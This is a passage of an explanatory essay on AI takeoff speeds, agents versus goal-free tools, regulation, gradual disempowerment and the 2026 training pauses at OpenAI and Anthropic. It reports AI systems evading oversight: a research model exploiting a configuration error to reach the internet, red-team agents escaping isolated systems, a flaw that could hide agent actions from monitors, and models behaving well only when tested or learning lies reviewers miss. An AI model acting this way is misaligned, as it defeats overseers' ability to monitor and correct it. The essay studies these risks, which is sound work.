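Human supervisors may be hard to keep. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that supervision can be expensive and can undermine the main reason for buying an agent, that it works by itself. Agents may also act too fast for anyone to follow. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI weakens the skills supervisors need. A clerk who has approved 10,000 correct payments will probably not read the next one closely. The company would still satisfy a rule that required human approval,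 but the agent would in effect be making the decisions. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to design agents around the needs of supervisors, including ways for them to keep practicing their judgment.

Aguirre admits that relying on tools would delay some medical advances, but argues that almost everyone could still benefit from superintelligence later, once people knew how to build it safely, whereas a mistake could be permanent. This is a good argument for humanity as a whole, though it offers little to someone who would die of a curable disease during the delay.

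### Holding competitors to the choice

Aguirre proposes four measures. Governments would track the computing power used for AI and cap how much developers may use to train and run a system. Developers of systems with all three dangerous properties would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if they were not negligent, while developers of more limited systems would be exempt. Safety requirements would rise with risk.

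Strict liability can directly reduce the incentive to build agents. Suppose an agent earns a company $10 million a year more than a tool would, but has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion of harm to other people. The expected harm is $20 million a year, so a company that had to pay for it would choose the tool. But a company with only $500 million can't pay more than that, so its expected cost is only $5 million and the agent is again more profitable than the tool. Liability therefore works less well for the largest disasters unless the law also requires insurance or sets limits in advance.

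Caps on computing power could work in advance, and Aguirre thinks governments could enforce them because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. The chips could also have limits built in. However, a cap restricts a system's size and speed, whether it is an agent or a tool. It might block a very large version of Bengio's Predictor while allowing a smaller model that runs as an agent. Governments would also have to tighten the cap regularly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. At that rate, after three years under an unchanged cap, a developer could match a system that today would need 27 times the computation allowed.

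Countries also compete. Genewein and colleagues warn that development could move to places with weaker rules, and that states which adopt powerful technologies tend to gain influence over those that don't. They think a harmonised international regime would be hard to achieve and perhaps unrealistic. Aguirre argues that the winner of such a race would not control what it had built, so the race between the United States and China only determines "which nation superintelligence gets first". A government that expected to keep control would think that holding back gave its rivals an advantage. If it accepted Aguirre's argument, it would have reason to hold back whatever its rivals did, and would want an agreement mainly to stop those rivals from endangering everyone.

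Genewein and colleagues think a large accident, or a credible near miss, could make further steps towards superintelligence politically or commercially impossible. Without such an event, companies' current caution is unlikely to last. Many withhold authority from agents because the agents are unreliable, and developers are working hard to make them more reliable.

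## Whether the change would be sudden or gradual

A large accident could lead governments to slow AI development, but only if it happened well before superintelligence arrived. Researchers disagree about how long the transition to superintelligence, or takeoff, would last. According to AI Impacts, Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. Other writers care less about the length of the takeoff than about whether one system would pull far ahead or many would improve together.

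Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in 2008 on a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky predicted what he called "FOOM". In a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he says that within weeks or hours an AI would become far more intelligent than anything else around, and could then quickly develop technologies that would take humans decades. Hanson thought growth might become very fast, but he expected the whole world to share in it.

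### Reinvesting intelligence

Yudkowsky's main argument, in *Hard takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008), compares intelligence to money in a bond. Someone who holds a $1,000 bond at 5% interest and spends the interest receives $50 every year. If she buys more bonds with the interest, she is earning about $570 a year after 50 years. Her total returns grow in a straight line in the first case and exponentially in the second:

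$$y = mt \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = my, \text{ so } y = e^{mt}.$$

Human knowledge has grown while human brains have stayed roughly the same, but an AI that can improve its own design would become a better researcher as its research advances. Yudkowsky argued that this process should either stall quickly, because each improvement leads to a smaller one, or accelerate sharply. Progress at a speed people could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely.

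One reader replied that the equation contains no such dividing line, since $m$ can take any value. At 3% growth a year, intelligence would double in about 23 years, and at 3% a day it would double in about 23 days. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a takeoff of six months if he also said that nobody could predict its path. Yudkowsky answered that we can't say exactly where an asteroid will go, but we can see that it would have to pass through a small region of space to hit Earth. The analogy makes a fair point about prediction in general, but it assumes that the human timescale is a small target, which the equation doesn't show.

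A third reader objected that an AI's core program would probably be small and already well optimised, while most of its mind would be an enormous number of learned connections. The AI might understand these no better than we understand our own brains. That is a good description of today's neural networks, which can't improve much by editing their own code. But the reader accepted that an AI could still design a better successor, which developers would then have to train.

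Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect a jump. Computers had become very fast before anyone knew how to make them think, so the first design that worked might immediately think much faster than a person. He also pointed out that humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, which suggests that a small final change can make a brain far more powerful. He called this only a light suggestion, since the two species split long enough ago for many changes to accumulate.

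His later report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), is about how much extra intelligence a system gains by reinvesting the intelligence it has. When MIRI released it, the institute explained that several people had written formulas for sudden economic growth, but very few had dealt formally with Good's idea of machines that design better machines. Yudkowsky reads the growth of our ancestors' brains as evidence that additional brain tissue brought increasing benefits, presumably because the wiring was improving too. If the benefits had fallen off, natural selection probably wouldn't have kept enlarging an organ that uses so much energy. He warns that this isn't a direct measure of how much intelligence a larger brain adds.

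Bostrom expressed the question as a ratio in *Superintelligence*:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}.$$

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, human developers supply nearly all the effort, but a sufficiently capable system would supply most of it, and the effort would then grow with the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance stayed constant, intelligence would grow exponentially. If recalcitrance rose in proportion to intelligence, this would offset the growing effort, and intelligence would grow by the same amount each year.

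Evidence about recalcitrance is mixed. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* notes that costs in many industries fall as total production rises, but that people who keep optimising one system often find each further gain harder. Bostrom's ratio therefore helps organise the disagreement but can't settle it without measurements.

### Large insights and small ones

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011. In a summary published with the transcript, *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Hanson said the key issue was how "chunky" the undiscovered insights about thinking are. Suppose one team finds an insight so powerful that its AI can search for the next one faster than all the other teams combined. That AI could find a second insight, rebuild itself, and continue until it had learned more in a few weeks than the rest of the world knew. Hanson accepted that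 this was possible but thought such insights were rare.

Hanson argued that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, which leak from one team to another. Two rival teams might each have thirty insights that the other lacks, so neither is far ahead. He compared intelligence to the quality of a city like New York, which depends on thousands of small things. Yudkowsky thought it was more like a car, a machine with a particular design that does a particular job. Yudkowsky also pointed out that organisations willing to pay for secrecy, such as America's National Security Agency, can keep secrets.

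Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about why humans, and not chimpanzees, became dominant. Hanson credited culture, which brings only small benefits until a species can pass on enough knowledge for it to accumulate. He argued that language took humans past that threshold without needing a great redesign of the brain, and that chimpanzees could not copy them. Yudkowsky replied that the brain appears to have a few major systems working together, much as the body has one heart rather than a hundred small ones.

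Even a clear lead might not be enough to take over a market. Yudkowsky mentioned an argument that a company whose simulated human workers ran 10% faster would soon win all the customers. But he also cited a finding that some factories are five times as productive as others, and that the worst take ten years to go out of business. He conceded that a lead might not be enough in practice, though "only because the market is inefficient".

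Hanson's account of where improvements come from has held up better. Genewein and colleagues report that AI algorithms have become more efficient mostly through many incremental changes, with only a few breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Hanson also expected future systems to get their abilities mainly from vast knowledge and computing power, which fits models that developers train on huge amounts of text. Yudkowsky had expected the first working AI to run on a single ordinary processor. But Yudkowsky was closer on how general AI systems would be, because one design now translates, writes programs and summarises contracts, which Hanson's comparison with a city gives little reason to expect.

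The debate also showed that whether a change counts as "sudden" depends on how fast everything else is changing. Hanson said that if AI improved greatly in one year while the world economy doubled every month, that year would be a long time. Twelve doublings would make the economy about 4,000 times larger, and rivals would have had many opportunities to catch up. He and Yudkowsky agreed that faster improvement makes one system more likely to pull ahead only if everything else keeps its usual speed.

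### Measuring takeoff by world output

Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and likewise over eight years before it doubles within two. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

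His basic argument is that a worse version of a technology is easier to build, so it comes first. If a very powerful AI could make the economy grow by 100% a year, a slightly weaker one should already have made it grow by perhaps 50%. He expected the gap between the two to be years, rather than months or decades. He regarded nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to the pattern.

Christiano did not think chimpanzees were a good counterexample. Natural selection favored chimpanzees that survived and reproduced, so it's no surprise that they are bad at science. Developers, by contrast, will select each generation of AI for usefulness, so systems just below human level should already be very useful.

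Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that two systems can be almost the same technically and have very different effects. An hour before the first nuclear reactor in Chicago reached a self-sustaining reaction, it was almost ready but produced hardly any power. Similarly, an AI that could hide only 95% of a plot from its operators would have reason to behave well, while one that could hide all of it might carry it out. Rules and delays might also limit the effect of weaker systems on economic output. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would not get it to patients much sooner. Yudkowsky therefore expected the world economy to grow normally until an AI was powerful enough to bypass human institutions altogether.

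Christiano has the better case about capability, since developers do try to make every version useful. But Yudkowsky's reply shows why a steady rise in capability might not appear in economic statistics. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* makes a similar point by dividing the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest.

Suppose AI produces $20 billion a year and its output grows tenfold every year, while the rest of the economy produces a constant $100 trillion a year. AI output reaches $200 billion after one year, $2 trillion after two, $20 trillion after three and $200 trillion after four. Total output rises from about $100 trillion to $120 trillion over the first three years, then jumps to $300 trillion in the fourth. AI output grows at the same rate throughout, but this takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition because total output more than doubles in one year without first doubling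 over a four-year period.

A takeoff can also be gradual by his definition and still leave people little time. An economy that doubled over four years, growing about 19% a year, and then doubled again in the fifth would quadruple in five years. At today's growth of roughly 3% a year, the first doubling alone would take more than 20 years.

### How often technologies jump

Past technologies give some idea of how unusual a sudden jump would be. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020, measures each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it was. If a machine's performance had been rising by two units a year and a new model added 200 units in five years, that would be 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

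The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, including 39 of at least a century. Only ten events produced a discontinuity of at least a century that clearly departed from a well-established trend. About a third of the trends (32%) contained such a discontinuity.

That figure is too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counts big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. It also considers the case where only a third of these meet a stricter standard like AI Impacts', which would leave 4 in 50, or 8%. Large jumps are therefore uncommon, but not rare enough to dismiss in advance.

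Whether progress looks sudden also depends on what one measures. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per unit of weight, but no clear progress in energy per dollar. After the printing press, the time it took for European book production to double fell from 104 years to 43, the kind of change that could transform a society without a single leap.

The two AI cases are some evidence against a sudden jump. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess program never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at once. The error rate in a major image-recognition contest also showed no jump that large in 2012, when the contest was won by AlexNet, a neural network that helped start the current period of AI.

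However, measuring jumps in years of progress makes them look small in a fast-moving field. If scores on a test normally rise by 10 points a year and a new system raises the record from 20 to 90 overnight, the jump equals only seven years of progress. AI Impacts wouldn't count that as even a moderate discontinuity, although anyone relying on the test would have had no warning. The AlexNet comparison is also based on only two years of earlier results.

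### What happens when AI does the research

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) study the runaway process that Good and Yudkowsky described, using quantities that researchers can try to estimate. They ask what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research, even if the supply of chips stopped growing. The systems would improve the software, so the same chips could run more or better AI researchers.

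The key quantity is $r$, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Call the total research $K$ and the efficiency $S$. In suitable units,

$$S = K^r \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{dK}{dt} = S.$$

The second equation means that research proceeds in proportion to how good the software is. For efficiency to double, total research must grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. But the researchers are also working twice as fast as they were during the previous doubling. Each doubling therefore takes

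$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{(1-r)/r}$$

times as long as the one before. If $r$ is above 1, progress speeds up. If it is below 1, progress slows down, even though the researchers keep getting better.

The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
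|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 7.2 years | 27 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 8 days | 1.7 years |

So even an accelerating process may take years. At $r = 1.2$, the first few doublings would feel much like ordinary progress. The starting speed matters as much as $r$. If automation sped up research enough that the first doubling took one month, ten doublings at $r = 1.2$ would take about six months.

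Eth and Davidson conclude from past improvements in AI algorithms that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, so $r$ could be above 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a range for $r$ from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. That range includes both a runaway process and one that fades. The two papers aren't independent evidence, because both rely heavily on the same earlier estimates.

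Davidson and Houlden also consider how much automation would speed up research at the start and how far software is from its physical limits. They take into account that a thousand researchers working in parallel achieve less than a thousand times as much as one. They give a 60% chance that the process would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time. Compressing three years into one would be a dramatic change, but much slower than the weeks or hours Yudkowsky had in mind.

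### Experiments, chips and harder problems

The model assumes that research depends only on researchers. AI research also needs experiments, which use expensive computing power, and training a new AI system from scratch takes months. Suppose a project requires six weeks of thinking and programming and four weeks of computing. If AI reduced the thinking and programming to an hour, the project would still take four weeks.

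Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also made experiments and training more efficient. If the four weeks of computing shrank to two and then to one, research could keep accelerating. Their argument works if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, but less well if they must test each idea on a model as large as the best current one, because those experiments would grow with the models. Genewein and colleagues expect AI researchers to face this limit even if they work at superhuman speed.

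Faster progress in chips could relieve the shortage. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of feedback, in which AI improves software, improves chip technology, or helps to produce more chips. The last two involve factories, which take much longer to build than a program takes to update, so they are less likely to produce a change within weeks.

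Thorstad doubts that any of this would lead to runaway growth. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures, that the slowest part of a process limits the whole, and that enormous increases in computing power often bring much smaller increases in intelligence. These are serious objections to the assumption that acceleration would continue for long, but they are weaker against a short burst. At $r = 1.2$, growth would in theory become infinite after about four and a half years. That is impossible, but a thousandfold improvement before the process hit its limits would still be enormous.

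Genewein and colleagues also regard sustained runaway growth as a strong assumption. Natural systems usually follow an S-shaped curve, in which growth speeds up, then slows and levels off. The researchers don't know whether AI would level off near human ability or far above it.

### The pace up to 2026

So far, the resources behind AI have grown very fast but fairly steadily. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as it did a year earlier and that investment grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together with the threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given result, this implies growth of a little over 11-fold a year, which they round down to a tenfold increase in "effective compute". All three rates are uncertain, and some estimates of the gain from algorithms are twice as high.

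If investment stopped growing, the other two trends would still make today's abilities much cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a job that costs $1 billion in computing now would cost about $250,000 in six years. Recent prices have fallen even faster. Since 2023, the price of reaching a fixed score on various tests has fallen by a factor of five to ten a year in one study and by an average factor of thirteen a year in another. Genewein and colleagues suggest that by 2026 the most expensive systems could, for example, produce hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs that a computer could check. Even if the best systems stopped improving, work like that could become cheap enough for almost anyone to commission.

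It is harder to tell whether the best systems are improving steadily. Genewein and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report, which found that performance had accelerated on many tests in recent years and that models had reached the top of the scale on many of them. But a test can make a moderate improvement in skill look like a leap. If a task has ten steps and a system must get all of them right, a system that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the task about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task about 60% of the time, and at 99%, about 90%.

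Researchers can partly avoid this by combining results from many tests into one scale, a method called benchmark stitching. A combined scale is better for judging the general trend, but it can hide a jump in a single important ability. For example, the combined score could rise smoothly even if a model suddenly became able to break into well-protected computers.

The steady record supports Hanson and Christiano about the years before AI could do most of its own research, but it is weaker evidence about what comes afterwards. AI already helps developers write code, tune training and design chips, though Genewein and colleagues say the automation of AI research has only just begun. They suggest looking for regular patterns in the early data that would show when self-improvement would level off. If each doubling in efficiency took less time than the last as AI did more of the work, with computing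 power held roughly constant, that would point to an $r$ above 1. If each doubling took longer, the runaway would be much less likely.

### Four routes from human level

Once AI reaches human level, Genewein and colleagues see four ways it could go further, which could all happen at the same time.

Developers could keep increasing computing power, model size and training data. This is the only route with a past trend to extrapolate, and probably the most gradual. It could stall if the money ran out. Some forecasts expect good text to run out this decade, which could also stall it if models could not generate enough training data to replace that text.

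A second possibility is a new kind of design, perhaps one that needs far less data or energy. Nobody can reliably forecast such a discovery, and it is the route most likely to cause a sudden jump, because a company that found a much better design could run it at once in data centres it had already built. Yudkowsky made nearly the same argument in 2008 about fast computers that lacked only the right program.

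Superintelligence could also come from many human-level systems working together. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company that can run 100 such systems could run 100,000 three years later. A research organisation of that size might outperform any human one, even if no member was better than a good scientist. Its members could exchange information much faster than people do, and its chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. But human teams benefit from having members who know different things, and copies of one model may all think alike. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much they would gain from working together.

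The fourth route is recursive improvement, which does not require rewriting code. Genewein and colleagues compare it to three ways in which humans became more capable. Genes changed the brain, as better designs change an AI. Culture let each generation start with what the last one had learned, and AI systems can likewise leave proofs, tools and data for their successors. Specialisation freed people to do new kinds of work. For example, Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had needed to spend his days farming, even if he had owned many textbooks.

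All these forms of self-improvement need a way to tell whether a change has made the system better. This is easy in chess, where a better program wins more games. It is much harder to judge whether a new system gives better advice about running a country, especially once it knows more than the people judging it. If developers could not produce reliable tests fast enough, self-improvement might stall or make the systems worse, especially in subjects where people can't check the answers.

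Genewein and colleagues suggest that it may be more realistic to expect a series of large changes, as AI transforms one field after another, than one great change when AI reaches human level.

None of these routes determines whether the resulting system has goals. Drexler's automated research, for example, could be fast without involving an agent, and a gradual route can still lead to one. The collective route could even produce an agent that nobody set out to build. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a fully automated corporation could develop aims distinct from those of its members, either by design or through competition between AI services. One service might set prices, another choose suppliers and a third decide which services to keep, based on how much money each had made. If the company replaced any service that reduced its profits, it could come to pursue profit more and more single-mindedly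 over the years, without a sudden change in any one system.

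## Whether gradual or goal-free AI would be safe

If a company's software drifted towards profit at any cost over several years, its managers, customers and regulators would have time to notice and object. In the worst case, the change is too fast for that, and the system has goals that lead it to resist correction. Slower change would remove some of the danger, as would a system without goals. But people could still lose control of their economies and governments gradually, and they could still use a system without goals against one another.

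### Why a gradual arrival should help

In a gradual takeoff, failures that people can catch and stop should come first, because weak systems are worse at predicting what people will notice. Carlsmith calls these early failures "warning shots". For example, a laboratory that notices an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut the system down. A system that had already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world would be much harder to remove. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who expects people to notice a serious problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably to stop building systems that keep failing in the same way.

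Defences would improve too. An AI that is very good at hacking by today's standards might achieve little against the defences of 2035, which other AI systems would help to run. AI can help find flaws quickly, but defences also depend on how fast people distribute the repairs. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, which it had found while its agents were testing its security. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but did not release a new version at the time, so users received the repair months later.

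A gradual takeoff also makes it less likely that one system will get far enough ahead to overpower everyone else. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that the top American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom more than a year ahead of Chinese models.

A serious incident could also lead to new laws, product recalls or international agreements. Carlsmith notes that the United States cut back on nuclear power after several accidents, and that ethical objections have held back human cloning. He therefore thinks people might well contain AI systems that seek power, even after some have done considerable harm.

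### Why warnings may not be enough

Carlsmith still thinks relying on warnings is overoptimistic. Developers may correct the behaviour they see without correcting its cause. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and reviewers catch 60. If developers penalise those 60, the model might learn not to lie or to tell only the kind of lie that reviewers miss, and in both cases reviewers would stop finding lies.

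More capable systems may also give fewer warnings, because they can better predict which attempts to gain power would fail. A fall in incidents could then mean either that developers had solved the problem or that the systems had become better at hiding it. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio compares current training to rewarding drivers for arriving early while placing speed detectors along the highway. The drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there. He says AI systems already behave well when they know they are being tested.

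Even a warning that everyone understands may not stop people from using a system. Carlsmith imagines scientists who engineer chimpanzees more intelligent than humans. The chimpanzees design vaccines and political strategies in return for food and entertainment. People might know that the chimpanzees would take power if that got them more food. But a government would find it very hard not to ask them for a vaccine during a pandemic, and a candidate who refused their advice might lose to one who accepted it. Carlsmith also gives the real example of climate change, which was still getting worse when he wrote in 2021, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s.

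### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, a safety test at OpenAI turned into a real attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the attack and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the company's "critical" level of cyberattack skill. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to a later company post.

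*“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a Yicai report, describes a new monitoring system that should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. Researchers call such overhead an "alignment tax", and Carlsmith warns that companies that accept it may fall behind companies that don't. OpenAI was already under pressure to grow faster. Its revenue rose to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, but Anthropic's passed $11.5 billion, and some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed.

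In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems, reached the internet and communicated across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restricted internet access.

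METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported in October that they had found more weaknesses during a review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times.

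Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), employees of OpenAI and Anthropic say that some unreleased models are harder to control and may never reach the public. Neither company has announced a general halt.

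Anthropic's delay was longer, and no particular incident prompted it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and said it would continue if the company was not satisfied by January. He still called a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

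Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check when training was due to start or when it does start. Anthropic also released new models in September and November. The blogger accepts that some delay probably did happen, because the company mentioned it in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. thezvi's more basic complaint, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself, even while it tries to raise the industry's standards. He considers even Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate".

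These events are encouraging evidence that companies can respond to warnings. People noticed the failures, and OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work within weeks. But the repairs it described after September mostly closed ways out of its systems and improved monitoring. They limit what an agent can do, but they don't change what it would do if it found another way out, whether the agents had lasting goals or were only pushing too hard to complete a task.

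The pauses were also short given how fast the work was moving. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a year that included a six-week halt would still bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. Close competition makes it harder for one system to gain a decisive lead, but it also makes each company reluctant to stop for long. By early December, OpenAI was training and releasing models again, and Anthropic's delay was due to end in January.

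### Catastrophe without a sudden jump

Even if people always stopped AI systems from seizing power, they might still lose control by handing it over. Christiano, who expected a gradual takeoff, described one way this could happen in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. AI is easiest to train towards results that people can measure. A city can measure reported crime more easily than crime itself, but a system trained to reduce reported crime might discourage victims from going to the police. People can correct one such mistake by changing the measure. But if companies, governments and the media all relied on systems like this, the figures could keep improving while people gradually lost the ability to tell what was happening.

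The essay also describes systems that learn to seek influence because it helped them in training. They might behave well for years, until a war or another shock caused many automated systems to fail at once and people could not regain control. This scenario still requires misaligned agents, but none of them has to become far more capable overnight.

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, which happen abruptly, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until one more shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares accumulative catastrophes to climate change, where no single emission matters much. In her scenario for 2040, propaganda and fake videos have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and networks of hijacked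 household devices can attack power grids. A country with a strong economy and a trusted government could probably survive a long blackout, but it would be far more dangerous where millions were out of work and nobody believed official instructions.

Kasirzadeh leaves it to other work to determine where the critical thresholds lie. Without knowing these, it is hard to tell a society close to collapse from one that is struggling but will recover. Many countries have recovered from wars and depressions, so the claim that the collapse would be permanent is the hardest part of her hypothesis to support.

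In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence without a collapse or an AI that seeks power. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Customers can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work to produce it, and those workers spend their wages on things they want. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national output, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Governments likewise need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI replaced most of these workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers, people could still vote and shop but would have much less leverage.

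Suppose a government collects $4 trillion a year from taxes on wages and $1 trillion from taxes on AI companies. A 10% fall in wages costs it $400 billion, while a 1% fall in AI profits costs it $10 billion. Years later, it collects $0.5 trillion from wages and $9.5 trillion from AI companies. A 10% fall in wages now costs it $50 billion, while a 1% fall in AI profits costs it $95 billion. The government once had a strong financial reason to protect workers, but now has a stronger one to protect the companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that rely on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens.

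The obvious remedies could make the problem worse. If the government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, people would come to rely on the state for money as it stopped needing them. The companies could also spend profits on lobbying for rules that let them replace more workers. Society could drift away from what people want even if every AI system followed its instructions.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes feedback that makes the harm worse but none that slows it down. People can organise against a technology or decide not to use it, and the pauses of 2026 show that companies sometimes hold back too. This is a good reason to doubt that society would slide steadily towards disaster. But Kulveit and colleagues explain why resistance might fail. For instance, a strike has little force against an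 employer that can replace the strikers with software.

Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. This timing makes resistance harder, because workers would have the least reason to resist while they still had the most power to do so. Jedlička thinks the expectation of superintelligence could itself cause an abrupt break in society, so gradual technical progress might still bring sudden conflict.

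Another possible reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that AI systems have owners. If every system followed its owner's instructions, power would move to a minority of people, but humanity as a whole would not lose it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would force owners to delegate decisions to AI too, since a company that waited for human decisions would lose to one that didn't. This is plausible for everyday decisions about prices and suppliers. It is less convincing for an owner's power to sell the company or change its purpose, because keeping that power doesn't have to slow the company down.

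### What changes if the system has no goals

Gradual disempowerment does not depend on AI having goals, so Drexler's services and Bengio's Predictor would not prevent it. They would remove other dangers, because a system without goals has no reason to hide a mistake so that it can stay in use, behave well in tests so that its developers will release it, or copy itself to avoid being switched off. Developers could withdraw a faulty version like any other software, though customers who relied on it might object. These advantages would last only until someone used the system to build an agent, which may take only a short program.

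A system without goals can still help a person who wants to cause harm. Chemists use software to predict whether a new drug would be toxic, and someone who wanted a poison could use the same predictions. Kasirzadeh cites a study by the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals on whether such software could help design compounds similar to the nerve agent VX. A guardrail like the one Bengio proposes could withhold dangerous answers, but a thief who copied the model could run it without the guardrail. A gradual takeoff would give governments time to secure the materials and prepare treatments before the most capable systems existed.

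People could also come to depend on advice they can't check. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians asking AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Suppose 50 governments ask the same honest predictor whether a new banking rule is safe. It wrongly predicts that the rule is safe, because nothing in its data resembles the crisis the rule will cause. All 50 governments adopt the rule and have the crisis at once, whereas if they had relied on different advisers, some would probably have rejected it. Governments could reduce the risk by consulting systems with different training and by trying new rules in one region first, though this would take longer.

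Finally, the lack of goals that makes an AI system easy to switch off could also help a few people keep power over everyone else. A dictator today depends on soldiers and police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. A program that predicts which citizens will organise a protest has no preference about what happens to them, so it can't refuse out of sympathy. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments may favour AI over human officials because AI systems, if successfully controlled, do not build their own power bases or challenge orders out of personal conviction.

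A sudden takeoff would increase this danger even if no AI agent were involved. If one government had the only superintelligent services for a year, it could design weapons and anticipate its opponents' plans. Several governments with comparable services could at least restrain one another. Bengio told CBS News that people could still use AI against each other even if alignment were solved, and that democracies will need "incredibly strong institutions" to resist the temptation to abuse AI's power.

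## How estimates multiply the conditions of the worst case

The worst case requires a superintelligence that is an agent, arrives suddenly, has the wrong goals and can overcome everyone who tries to stop it. Critics often say that so many conditions make this case improbable, and multiplying the probabilities supports that conclusion. But the result doesn't apply to other dangers, such as a government using goal-free software to crush its opponents, which requires hardly any of those conditions.

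### The chain rule

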